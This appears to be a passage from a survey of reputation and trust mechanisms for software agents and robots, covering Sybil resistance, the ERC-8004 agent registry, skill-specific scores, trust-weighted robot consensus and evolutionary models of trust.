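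Dana could tell the two networks apart because she has dealt with agents in only one of them. But a score that uses her past dealings depends on who requests it, so it is not symmetric.

One such score is the maximum flow from the truster to the trustee. Each rating is treated as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the rating, without dividing by the total. Dana's score for Finn is the most water that could flow from her to him through the whole network. If she rates him 1 and nobody else rates him, his score is 1. He can create a hundred accounts and connect them with pipes of any size, but all the water has to come through the pipe from Dana, so none of his accounts can score more than 1.

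This protection has several drawbacks. There is no common ranking, so each truster needs a separate calculation. If no chain of ratings leads from Dana to an agent, its score from her is zero, however well it has served others. And because every chain must start with one of Dana's own ratings, she can't learn much from everyone else's if she has dealt with few agents.

Maximum flow does not stop every manipulation either. Suppose Dana rates Finn 2 and Eli 1, and Finn rates Eli 2. Eli scores 3 and Finn scores 2. If Finn withdraws his rating, Eli falls to 1, and Finn moves ahead without creating any false accounts.

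Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. No false account scores more than Finn, but if a score of 1 is enough to get a free service, Finn can use a hundred accounts with that score to get a hundred services. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure an attack by the ratio of the total score of all the attacker's accounts to what the attacker earned by honest work. They call the attack strongly beneficial if this ratio can grow without limit. Maximum flow allows such attacks.

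Stannat and colleagues also re-examine an impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes, which applies even to scores that depend on the truster. Suppose Eli has good standing with Dana, and a stranger who has worked only for Eli can get a service from her on the strength of Eli's report. Eli can then invent such a stranger, and Dana will serve it too because she can't tell it from a real one. Seuken and Parkes concluded that the attacker gains infinitely more than it contributes. Stannat and colleagues object that Eli did real work to earn his standing, and show that the result no longer holds if this work counts as part of his contribution. The basic difficulty remains, though, because any system that lets newcomers benefit from an introduction also rewards people for introducing fake identities of their own.

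### Coming back under another name

An agent can also use new identities one after another. The textbook chapter *Attacks and Defences* describes the usual plan, in which an agent builds a good reputation through many small transactions, cheats on one very large one, leaves, and returns under a new identity.

Whether an agent gains by returning under a new name depends on how the system scores newcomers. The beta score gives them 0.5. An agent with more bad outcomes than good ones scores below that, so it gains by starting again. In EigenTrust, a newcomer without starting weight scores zero, the lowest possible score, so a bad agent gains nothing by changing its name. An agent can still build up a reputation, cheat and return under a new name, but it has to build up its reputation again each time.

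This protection disadvantages honest newcomers, because they look exactly like returning cheats. They can't earn a score until somebody takes a chance on them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest in *AgentReputation* that new agents could be asked for a larger deposit, restricted to isolated test environments, or given demonstration tasks. They haven't tested these options, and say the right balance is still unknown.

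### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and is meant to supply the judgements about trust that MCP and A2A leave to the application. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services.
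- The reputation registry stores ratings, each with a number and up to two labels such as "uptime".
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

The owner of an identity token can sell it, and the ratings transfer with it. A truster therefore can't assume that the current owner earned them.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of them.

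| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
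| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flag reviewers whose accounts received their first money from a common source. A common source alone doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since a company may fund accounts for many independent users. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence, because they work through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels.

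The scores would be hard to use even if all the reviewers were honest. The same field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Scores labeled "review" use two different scales, so a 4 may be excellent or terrible.

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, and the number in a rating can be as large as 10³⁸. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to any target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

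(n + 1)τ − n · m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but not much else. Most agents have so few ratings that one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent's score past 90. A median score is harder to move than an average because an attacker has to supply about half of the ratings, but flagged reviewers already supply 92.6 per cent of the ratings on Base.

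ERC-8004's summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include, and the specification warns that an unfiltered average is open to false identities. This makes the score asymmetric in Cheng and Friedman's terms, which is an improvement. But the standard doesn't specify how a truster should choose the list, and Xiong and colleagues report that the systems expected to rate reviewers don't exist yet. EigenTrust similarly leaves open where its starting weights come from.

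The study doesn't show that anybody has lost money by relying on these scores. The sums are small so far. On Base, the median agent in the study's payment data had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score there.

The registries have grown quickly since May, but far fewer addresses submit ratings than register agents. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains, made from 321,100 addresses. The 505,567 ratings it reports came from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address submitted all the ratings on the Gnosis blockchain.

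### What a proof about the registry would cover

The registries are short programs with precise rules, so they are good candidates for formal verification. Shen and colleagues mention Certora and KEVM as tools that can prove properties of such programs. One could try to prove, for example, that nobody can submit a rating in another account's name, that withdrawing a rating marks it as withdrawn without deleting it, and that the summary correctly averages the selected ratings. Like the convergence of EigenTrust, these properties would hold however the agents behaved.

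Claims about the rule against self-rating need careful wording. The registry rejects a rating if the sender owns or operates the agent at that moment. It does not follow that no agent has a rating from its current owner, because someone can rate an agent and buy it afterwards. The check also only compares addresses, so an owner can still rate the agent from a second account.

A proof about the program cannot establish that a rating is true, because the service takes place outside the program. The program receives only an address, a number and some labels, which can be the same whether the reviewer was satisfied, was bribed or never used the service.

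Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable payment or task. The registry could enforce this rule, and a proof could confirm that it does. The rule would make false ratings more expensive, but an owner could still pay his own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. Money already circulates this way, though not necessarily to support false ratings. Shen and colleagues report that on 4 December 2025, at least 42 per cent of the volume on one payment system for agents was the same dollars moving from account to account.

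### Reputation for a particular skill

An accurate score can still mislead if it covers the wrong kind of work. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits, with an 85 per cent success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably favour the first agent even for a security audit. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record for each type of task.

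Keeping a separate record for each skill leaves less evidence in each record. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies a compromise that borrows evidence from related skills. An agent's score for a skill is a weighted average of its task results. Tasks in that skill get full weight, tasks in related skills get a smaller weight β, and tasks in unrelated skills are excluded.

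In simulations, borrowing evidence between skills helped when agents differed greatly, the skills were related and there were few observations of each. With one observed task per skill, it reduced the average shortfall against the best available agent from 0.176 to 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1. With plenty of observations, separate records did equally well, and borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices worse.

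Xia and Wang also looked at published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps for things such as payments, music and phone calls. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best agent overall raised the success rate from 48.8 to 54.2 per cent. On a harder set of tasks, the average score improved by only 0.01. Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the agents and to measure them, so the gain can't be negative and may be partly luck. The agents also use models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o.

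Borrowing creates a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose an agent has completed B note-taking tasks perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. Its score for phone tasks is

(β · B · 1) / (β · B) = 1.

Both β and B cancel, so an agent can get a perfect score in a skill it doesn't have by completing one easy note-taking task. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data, it got the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. A cheating agent that returned under a new name could do the same. Signed or independently checked records don't help, because the agent did complete the note-taking tasks.

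The defence that worked was to let an agent borrow from its record in other skills only if it had at least one direct result in the skill being judged. An attacker could get around this by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win. Under this rule, an honest agent that is new to a skill, and so has the most to gain from borrowing, gets no benefit from its record elsewhere. The experiment couldn't show this drawback because all its honest agents had phone results.

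Xia and Wang conclude that limiting the number of easy tasks can't work, because B cancels in their formula. A limit would have an effect with the beta score, however. If each borrowed success counts as β of a success, the agent's score is (βB + 1) / (βB + 2), which rises with B. With β = 0.1, one note-taking task gives the agent a score of about 0.52, and it needs 80 such tasks to reach 0.9.

All of this applies only to tasks whose results a program can check. For a translation or a piece of advice, the evidence is usually a reviewer's opinion, and the truster again has to find out whether the reviewer exists.

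## Robots that judge their neighbours from noisy signals

A reputation registry does not show whether two reviewers are separate people or one person with two accounts. Robots that communicate by radio have some evidence about this, because two messages from the same transmitter reach the receiver in much the same way. In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) prove that a team of robots can use such evidence to exclude its malicious members, even if they are the majority.

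### Agreeing on a number

The robots have to agree on a number, such as a common speed or heading. Each robot starts with its own value and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours' values. If all the robots are honest and the network is connected, their values converge to a weighted average of the starting values.

A single malicious robot can spoil this by ignoring everyone else. Suppose every honest robot starts at 0 and gives a weight of 1/10 to an attacker that always sends 5. The honest robots move to 0.5, then to 0.95, and after 22 steps they are 90 per cent of the way to 5, so they still agree with one another but are converging on the attacker's value.

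Older defences look for inconsistencies in the messages themselves. With these defences, honest agents can always reach agreement if and only if the malicious agents number less than half the network's connectivity, which is the minimum number of routes between any two agents that share no intermediate agent. If a value travels by five such routes, two attackers can corrupt at most two copies, leaving a correct majority, but three attackers can corrupt three.

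### The rule and its assumptions

Yemini and colleagues add a second source of information. Whenever a robot receives a message, it also obtains a trust observation α, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the sender is to be legitimate. The estimate is noisy, so the robot adds up its observations of each neighbour:

β = Σ (α − 1/2)

This sum is the trust score. For example, observations of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 give a score of 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The robot trusts every neighbour whose score is at least 0 and gives each of them the same weight, at most 1/κ, where κ is a setting. Other neighbours get no weight. The robot repeats this judgement at every step, so it can drop a neighbour and readmit it later. The designer can make the robots wait for the first T₀ observations before they start averaging.

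The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The honest robots form a connected network among themselves. Otherwise, excluding the malicious robots could split the team into groups that settle on different values.
- Observations average more than 1/2 for honest senders and less than 1/2 for malicious ones.
- All observations are independent, and those a robot makes of any one neighbour always follow the same distribution.
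- All values lie in a known range from −η to η, since a robot that sent anything outside it would give itself away.

The behaviour assumption is very weak in what it lets malicious robots communicate, since they may send any values in the range, coordinate with one another and tell different neighbours different things. But it also gives them no control over the observations, which is a very strong assumption.

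Under these assumptions, Yemini and colleagues prove three results. First, with probability 1, there is a finite time after which no honest robot misjudges any neighbour. Second, the honest robots converge to a common value, however many malicious robots there are. Third, the distance between this value and the one they would have reached without malicious robots has a bound that shrinks exponentially as T₀ grows.

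This doesn't contradict the classical limit, which applies to agents that have only messages to rely on. Attackers can outvote honest agents when the defence depends on comparing messages, but here each robot uses its own observations to judge each neighbour separately, without a vote.

### Why the errors stop

Let c be the margin by which the average observation differs from 1/2, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for honest and malicious senders. After t observations, a malicious neighbour's score averages −tc. The robot wrongly trusts this neighbour only if the score is at least 0, which means that chance has raised it by tc or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the error bound for the beta score, limits the probability of this to

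exp(−2tc²).

The same bound applies to wrongly rejecting an honest neighbour. With c = 0.1, the bound is about 0.018 after 200 observations and 0.00005 after 500.

The probability of error shrinks so fast from step to step that its sum over all steps is finite. Small probabilities alone wouldn't show that errors ever stop, because there are infinitely many steps. For c = 0.1, the sum is about 50, so a robot misjudges a given neighbour at most about 50 times on average over all time. Because this average is finite, the number of errors is finite with probability 1, a result known as the Borel–Cantelli lemma. There are finitely many pairs of robots, so with probability 1 the whole team eventually stops making errors.

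From then on, the malicious robots have no weight, and the honest ones average among themselves with fixed weights. Their network is connected, so they converge. However, they start from the values they had at the last error, which the attackers may already have influenced. The robots also cannot tell when the last error has happened.

Waiting before averaging deals with the first problem, since early errors do no harm if nobody is using the judgements yet. For L honest and M malicious robots, the probability that any honest robot misjudges any neighbour after the wait is at most

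R = L · (L + M) · exp(−2T₀c²) / (1 − exp(−2c²)).

The first two factors account for every pair, and the fraction sums the errors from T₀ onwards. The table applies this formula to 15 honest and 15 malicious robots with c = 0.1.

| Observations so far | Bound on misjudging one neighbour now | Bound on misjudging it now or later | Bound on any error in the team, now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.92 | none below 1 |
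| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | none below 1 |
| 800 | 0.0000001 | 0.000006 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.00005 |

So 500 observations are plenty for one judgement, but the proof gives no useful guarantee about the whole team until several hundred steps later. Increasing the number of attackers from 15 to 45 doubles R, but only about 35 more observations are needed to make up for it.

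Yemini and colleagues show that the final value deviates by at most about 4ηR/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. (Their final theorem gives half this bound, but the supporting proof gives the larger figure.) With η = 5, T₀ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.02.

The formula for R already gives a stronger result. With probability at least 1 − R, no robot misjudges another after the wait, and the robots then reach exactly the right value. If δ is smaller than R, the deviation bound exceeds 4η, which makes it useless because values in the range differ by at most 2η. The designer therefore only needs to make T₀ long enough for R to be acceptable.

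In simulations, much shorter waits were enough. Yemini and colleagues connected 15 honest robots to up to 30 malicious ones, with a margin of only 0.05. The classical limit for this network is two attackers. In one attack, the malicious robots all sent the most extreme value, and in another they stayed close to the honest average and pulled it gradually to one side. After waiting 150 steps, the deviation was negligible in every case. R doesn't fall below 0.01 for this setup until about 3,300 steps. Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it covers observations anywhere between 0 and 1, while the simulated ones stayed within 0.3 of their average. Yemini and colleagues also give tighter bounds for when the variance is known.

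### Why radio signals fit the assumptions

The proof takes the trust observations as given, so its practical value depends on whether robots can obtain them. The main example is a robot that pretends to be several robots. A radio signal reaches the receiver directly and by reflection off walls and other objects, so its strength varies with direction in a characteristic pattern. Two messages from the same transmitter have very similar patterns, even if they are sent under different names. Earlier work by members of the same group turned this similarity into a score that, in theory and in experiments, was close to one end of its scale for false identities and close to the other for real robots.

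The attacker controls the name and value in each message, but not the positions of the walls that affect its signal. To give a false identity its own convincing signal pattern, it would probably need another transmitter in another place, which is much harder to arrange than a second account on a registry.

Independence is also plausible, because much of the error comes from random noise in the radio channel. Yemini and colleagues warn that independence may fail in the uncommon case where the robots and their surroundings are completely still. If 500 readings all contain the same error, they give no more information than one, and the bound for a single reading with c = 0.1 is 0.98. Statistical tests of a language model have the same problem when its answers are not independent.

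The signal also reveals only certain kinds of dishonesty. If an attacker takes control of a genuine robot and makes it report false speeds, the robot still has its own transmitter, so its radio pattern looks legitimate and the other robots' observations of it average more than 1/2. The second assumption is then false, and the other robots will eventually trust it permanently. In their survey of such methods, *How Physicality Enables Trust*, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) warn that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness" and argue that a measure of trust for physical agents must also account for their behaviour.

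### An agent that behaves well first

The trustee chooses its behaviour, so using behaviour as evidence changes the problem. Suppose a robot now gets its observations by checking its neighbours' reports against its own sensors. Accurate reports give an average observation of 0.6 and false ones give 0.4, so the margin is still 0.1.

An attacker reports accurately for 500 steps, which raises its score to about 50. It then starts to lie, and each lie lowers the score by 0.1 on average, so the score takes about 500 lies to return to 0. Until then, the other robots accept nearly everything it sends. In the earlier example, an attacker needed only 22 steps to move the whole team 90 per cent of the way to its number. The robots eventually exclude this attacker, but they cannot undo what it did.

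The calculation of exp(−2tc²) is still correct, but it no longer applies because the attacker's observations don't all follow the same distribution. Waiting longer before averaging now makes matters worse, because an attacker that behaves well during a wait of 1,000 steps builds up enough credit for about 1,000 lies.

A lying robot could also avoid exclusion altogether by lying at random 40 per cent of the time. Its observations would then average 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. They would all follow the same distribution, so by the theorem's argument every honest neighbour would, after some finite time, trust the liar forever.

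A forgetting factor, like the one for the beta score, would speed up detection. If the robots multiply the old score by 0.99 before adding each new observation, a long record of good behaviour raises the score to only about 10, and about 69 lies bring it back to zero. But the score then depends mostly on the last few hundred observations, so the error bound for a steady neighbour never falls below about 0.019. The error probabilities no longer have a finite sum, so the proof that errors stop no longer works.

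### Attackers that choose when to attack

In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025), malicious agents can decide at each step whether to attack, based on their past attacks and in coordination with others. An agent that isn't attacking produces the same average observation as an honest one.

Comparing scores with a fixed value of 1/2 per observation fails against such agents, as the liar above shows. Akgün and colleagues instead have each robot find the neighbour with the highest total and trust everyone whose total is close enough to it. The permitted gap grows with time:

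gap(t) = √((1 + ε)(t + 1) ln(t + 1)), with ε a small positive number

The totals of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance, roughly in proportion to √t. The permitted gap grows slightly faster, so honest robots eventually stop rejecting one another. An attacker that attacks a fixed share of the time, such as the agent that lies 40 per cent of the time, falls behind in proportion to t, so its shortfall eventually exceeds the permitted gap and it is caught.

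It also catches the agent that turns bad after 500 good steps, though not much sooner than the original rule does. In the example, each lie puts the attacker 0.2 points further behind an honest neighbour, so it passes the permitted gap after about 390 lies instead of 500. The advantage grows with the length of the good record. After 5,000 good steps, exclusion takes about 1,160 lies, compared with 5,000 under the original rule.

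The guarantee covers only agents that attack often enough to eventually fall behind by at least twice the permitted gap and stay there. The probability of an attack can fall towards zero over time, for example as 1/(t + 1)^0.4, but not as fast as 1/√t.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that lies 22 times and then behaves perfectly. Its lies lower its total by about 4.4 points, while the permitted gap after 1,000 steps is about 83. A rule strict enough to exclude this agent would also exclude honest robots if observations vary evenly by up to 0.3 either way, because the totals of two honest neighbours would then typically differ by about 6 points after 1,000 steps. Yet if every honest robot gives the liar a weight of 1/10, those 22 lies are enough to move the team 90 per cent of the way to the value the liar reports.

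In simulations with 20 honest and 30 malicious agents, Akgün and colleagues found that agents that attacked constantly were excluded after about 20 steps on average, while those that attacked half the time lasted longer. Attackers that lasted longer generally caused more deviation.

Even this theorem assumes that every attack lowers the average observation. That is reasonable if attacking means sending from a false identity. But if robots judge their neighbours by conduct, an attacker may find a lie that the other robots can't distinguish from an accurate report, and then no number of observations will expose it.

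### Other ways to relax the theorem

Waiting for T₀ steps is awkward for robots that have to act quickly, and all of them must start averaging at the same moment. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let the robots start at once but hold on to their own starting values at first:

new value = a · starting value + (1 − a) · average over trusted robots

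The weight a decreases over time as the robots' judgements become more reliable. When a = 0.9, a malicious neighbour with a weight of 1/10 in the average has an effective weight of 1/100. The more slowly a falls, the closer the robots end up to the right value, but the longer they take to agree. Ballotta and colleagues prove that the robots reach agreement no matter how many malicious robots there are. Their proof uses the same exponential error bound, so it also relies on observations that are informative on average. They tested the method in numerical experiments on platoons of self-driving cars.

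The 2021 theorem assumes that all honest senders have the same average observation and that all malicious senders share a different one. Yemini and colleagues made this assumption only to simplify the presentation. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (2025) drops it for games in which each player's cost depends on its own choice and everyone's combined choices. Without the assumption, the smallest margin determines how fast the error bound falls. Because the margin is squared in the exponent, a link with a margin of 0.02 needs 25 times as many observations as one with a margin of 0.1 to reach the same bound.

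Other work uses trust observations for different tasks but keeps the strong assumptions. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2022), robots report to a central computer, which decides whether an event has occurred. The trust values must still be independent and follow one distribution for honest robots and another for malicious ones. The computer must also know or be able to estimate both distributions.

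Proofs tend to assume more about detection when there is no physical signal. *A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience* (2025) concerns agents that jointly solve an optimisation problem, and it suggests computing trust from discrepancies in the data they exchange. Its theorem about malicious agents assumes that the others have already identified them, and shows that the remaining agents can converge once they ignore the malicious ones. The 2021 proof also covers the difficult part, which is showing that the errors stop.

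*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026), also on joint optimisation, proposes that agents keep their link to a suspect with a lower probability in each round, rather than cutting it off completely. An honest agent under suspicion can then still contribute sometimes. The random cuts also preserve a balance in the weights, so mixing the agents' values doesn't change their average.

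Researchers outside the group have questioned how often suitable observations exist. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) describes the requirement for trust values as "quite strong to some extent" and restricts the agents' cost functions instead. The criticism seems fair for robots whose attackers control genuine hardware, and even more so for software. A purchasing agent that receives a quote over the internet has no pattern of reflections to examine. It can only examine the past behaviour of the seller's agent, which may have chosen that behaviour with later gains in mind.

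## Populations that learn whether to trust

If agents adapt by a known rule, it is sometimes possible to prove how a whole population of them will eventually behave. The usual choice of rule is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average, for instance because agents copy their more successful neighbours.

### A game in which trust dies out

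*The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) divides a population into investors (the trusters), trustworthy trustees and untrustworthy trustees. Each investor pays in one unit, and the trustees share the money equally. A trustworthy trustee gives the investors R₁ times what it received and keeps the same amount for itself. An untrustworthy one returns nothing and keeps R₂ times what it received. R₁ is greater than 1, and R₂ lies between R₁ and 2R₁, so cheating pays the trustee more but creates less wealth overall.

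If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the shares of investors, trustworthy trustees and untrustworthy trustees, their payoffs are:

investor: R₁ · y₂/(y₂ + y₃) − 1

trustworthy trustee: R₁ · y₁/(y₂ + y₃)

untrustworthy trustee: R₂ · y₁/(y₂ + y₃)

The replicator equation then gives the speed at which each share changes:

rate of change of yₖ = yₖ · (payoff of k − average payoff)

Here is one step with R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 8. The average payoff is 5.1.

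| | Share | Payoff | Rate of change | Share 0.1 time units later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.5 · (3.8 − 5.1) = −0.65 | 0.435 |
| Trustworthy trustees | 0.40 | 6 | 0.4 · (6 − 5.1) = 0.36 | 0.436 |
| Untrustworthy trustees | 0.10 | 8 | 0.1 · (8 − 5.1) = 0.29 | 0.129 |

The share of untrustworthy trustees grows by 29 per cent, while the share of trustworthy trustees grows by only 9 per cent.

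Abbass and colleagues conclude from their equations and plots that even a tiny initial share of untrustworthy trustees eventually drives out all the investors. This is not one of their four theorems, but it has a short proof. As long as there are investors, untrustworthy trustees earn more than trustworthy ones, so the ratio of untrustworthy to trustworthy trustees, y₃/y₂, keeps rising. Suppose the investors' share did not tend to zero. The ratio would then rise without limit, and eventually fewer than one trustee in R₁ would be trustworthy. From then on, investors would lose money while trustees never do, so the investors' share would shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

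Solving the equations for the example gives a final population with no investors, about 13 per cent trustworthy trustees and 87 per cent untrustworthy ones. Some trustworthy trustees remain because nobody earns anything once the investors are gone, so nobody has a reason to switch. The final mix is almost the same if only one trustee in a million is untrustworthy at the start, but reaching it takes longer.

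### What a stability proof guarantees

Without any untrustworthy trustees, the same population settles at 5/11 investors and 6/11 trustworthy trustees, and everyone earns 5. If a few investors became trustworthy trustees, each trustee would earn less, and the population would return to this mix. But a single untrustworthy trustee would earn about 6.7, so its strategy would spread. Anyone claiming stability therefore has to specify which disturbances the claim covers.

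The usual way to prove stability is to calculate how a small change in each share affects each rate of change. These effects form the Jacobian matrix, whose eigenvalues show whether small disturbances grow or shrink. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so the population returns to it after any small enough disturbance. The proof does not guarantee that the population would reach the equilibrium from further away, or limit how long that would take.

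Lim and Masuda (2023), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, object that investors in the original game cannot refuse to invest and can become trustees by imitation, so the game ends with everyone a trustee. In their version, roles are fixed, investors may decline to invest, and players imitate only others in the same role. Without outside help, investing still dies out from any mixed starting population.

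Lim and Masuda then add an institution that rewards trustworthy trustees. It charges every trustee the same fee, so the fee does not affect whether cheating pays. Suppose that each group has as many trustees as investors, and that when everyone invests, an untrustworthy trustee earns 1 and a trustworthy one 0.6. In the simplest version, where each extra investment adds the same value, the outcome depends on the reward as follows:

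| Reward | Long-run behaviour from a mixed start |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody invests |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | Investment and trustworthiness rise and fall in endless cycles |
| Above 0.4 | Everyone invests and every trustee is trustworthy |

With a reward of 0.2, the cycles go around a point where half the investors invest and 62.5 per cent of trustees are trustworthy. When more than half invest, cheating becomes profitable and spreads. Investors then withdraw, the reward exceeds the gains from cheating, and trustworthiness recovers. The equilibrium is only weakly stable, because a small disturbance neither grows nor dies away. The result for rewards above 0.4 is stronger than local stability because it covers every mixed starting point.

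The outcome also depends on who gets the reward. If the institution pays only the investors, and pays them more than the one unit they could lose, everyone invests and every trustee cheats.

### Penalties and the cost of checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI users and the companies that create the systems. It defines trust as checking less often, an idea Han, Perret and Powers (2020) developed in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*. Some users always adopt a system, some never do, and some check it every round and stop using it after a bad result. Others start by checking every round and switch to occasional checks after a long enough run of good or bad results. Creators choose between safe AI, which costs them extra, and unsafe AI, which exposes them to a penalty when people use it.

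Bashir and colleagues prove that a market with no adopters and only unsafe creators is stable if unsafe AI harms its users. They also prove that a market with only safe creators, where everyone adopts without checking, is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case the outcome depends on the starting point.

In a simplified case with only two kinds of user, those who always adopt and those who never do, the outcome depends on the starting shares. Suppose a user gains 4 from adopting safe AI and loses 0.8 from adopting unsafe AI, while a creator loses 0.5 by making its AI safe and the penalty is 1. Users benefit from adopting if more than a sixth of creators are safe, and creators benefit from being safe if more than half of users adopt. If 90 per cent of users adopt and 90 per cent of creators are safe, both shares rise to 100 per cent.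 If both shares start at 10 per cent, they fall to zero, even though the penalty is twice what a creator loses by making its AI safe.

Checking by users can make safety the more profitable choice even when the penalty is too low to do so alone. With a penalty of 0.1, a creator that earns 4 from each use makes 3.5 per round by being safe. An unsafe creator makes 3.9 once from a user who checks, which averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds. But when most creators are safe, users who skip the checks save money and become more common, and an unsafe creator earns 3.9 from each of them every round.

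Bashir and colleagues plotted this case for three checking costs. At the lowest cost, creators became fully safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, users abandoned the technology and creators became unsafe. Their equations imply that full safety cannot last even at the lowest cost. As creators approach full safety, users who never check earn the most and eventually take over, and then unsafe creators spread again. The plot may end before this happens.

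### An institution with its own interests

The penalties and rewards above come from an institution that applies its rules faithfully. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, consider a platform that earns a commission c on every sale, even when the seller cheats. A good seller and the buyer each gain r, where r < 1. A bad seller cheats, gaining 1 while the buyer loses 1. The platform labels a good seller "good" with probability g and a bad seller "good" with probability b. Buyers know these probabilities and purchase when they expect to gain, while sellers copy whichever type earns more.

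If g(r − c) is greater than b(1 − c), the market has one stable mix, in which the share of good sellers is

(1 − b) / (r(1 − g) + 1 − b).

With r = 0.85, g = 0.8 and b = 0.2, this is 82 per cent. A market with only good sellers would be unstable, because buyers would ignore the labels and a cheat would earn more than anyone else. When fewer than 82 per cent of sellers are good, buyers purchase only from sellers with a good label, which gives good sellers the advantage again.

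Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin conclude that the platform has an incentive to inflate ratings. If the commission is 0.45 and the platform raises b from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of good sellers falls to 78 per cent, but by their formula the share of visits that end in a sale rises from 84.7 to 85.6 per cent. Buyers stop purchasing altogether if b exceeds 0.58, which limits how far the platform can inflate ratings.

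The platform's incentive to inflate its ratings seems to depend on a small assumption, though. At the stable mix, a buyer who sees a bad label expects to break even, and in the model such buyers purchase half the time. But good sellers would then earn 0.36 per visit and bad ones 0.33, so the mix would still be changing. To keep it constant, these buyers would have to purchase 58 per cent of the time before the change in b and 40 per cent after it. Total sales would then fall from about 87 to 83 per cent of visits, and the platform would lose money by inflating its ratings.

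### Ev-Trust and markets of language-model agents

*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) applies replicator dynamics to language-model agents that buy and sell services. Each buyer scores a provider on how well its answer matches the request and how far that answer departs from the provider's earlier ones. The buyer then combines this trust score with its neighbours' opinions. Providers with high scores get more work at higher prices, and each provider accounts for this future income when choosing between good service, poor service and fraud.

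The main theorem gives a condition under which a market of honest buyers and providers is stable. Honest buyers must do better than malicious ones, and each provider must give future business a weight greater than

(cost of good service − cost of fraud) / (high payment · advantage in being selected).

In one of Wang and colleagues' sample transactions, good service costs the provider $5 and the payment is $15. If fraud costs the provider $1, including the risk of a penalty, and a good reputation raises the chance of selection by 0.4, the weight must exceed 4/6, or about 0.67. If noisy evaluations halve that increase to 0.2, the weight must exceed 1.33.

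This result is local. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues claim that the market reaches full honesty from any start that includes some honest agents, but their argument assumes that honest providers earn more than fraudulent ones in every population. Their own numerical analysis contradicts this assumption, though it doesn't affect the local theorem. They find another equilibrium where about 19 per cent of providers and 24 per cent of buyers are honest, and honest and fraudulent providers must earn the same there. This equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts populations from some directions and repels them in others, so at least the populations on the paths leading into it never become fully honest.

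The theorem also compares good service only with fraud, so it does not rule out an invasion by providers that deliver low-effort, mediocre work. In the experiments, such providers took part in 14.2 per cent of interactions under Ev-Trust, compared with 10.1 per cent under EigenTrust. Ev-Trust did better against providers that start honestly and then turn to fraud, which took part in 9.5 per cent of interactions, compared with 12.9 per cent under EigenTrust.

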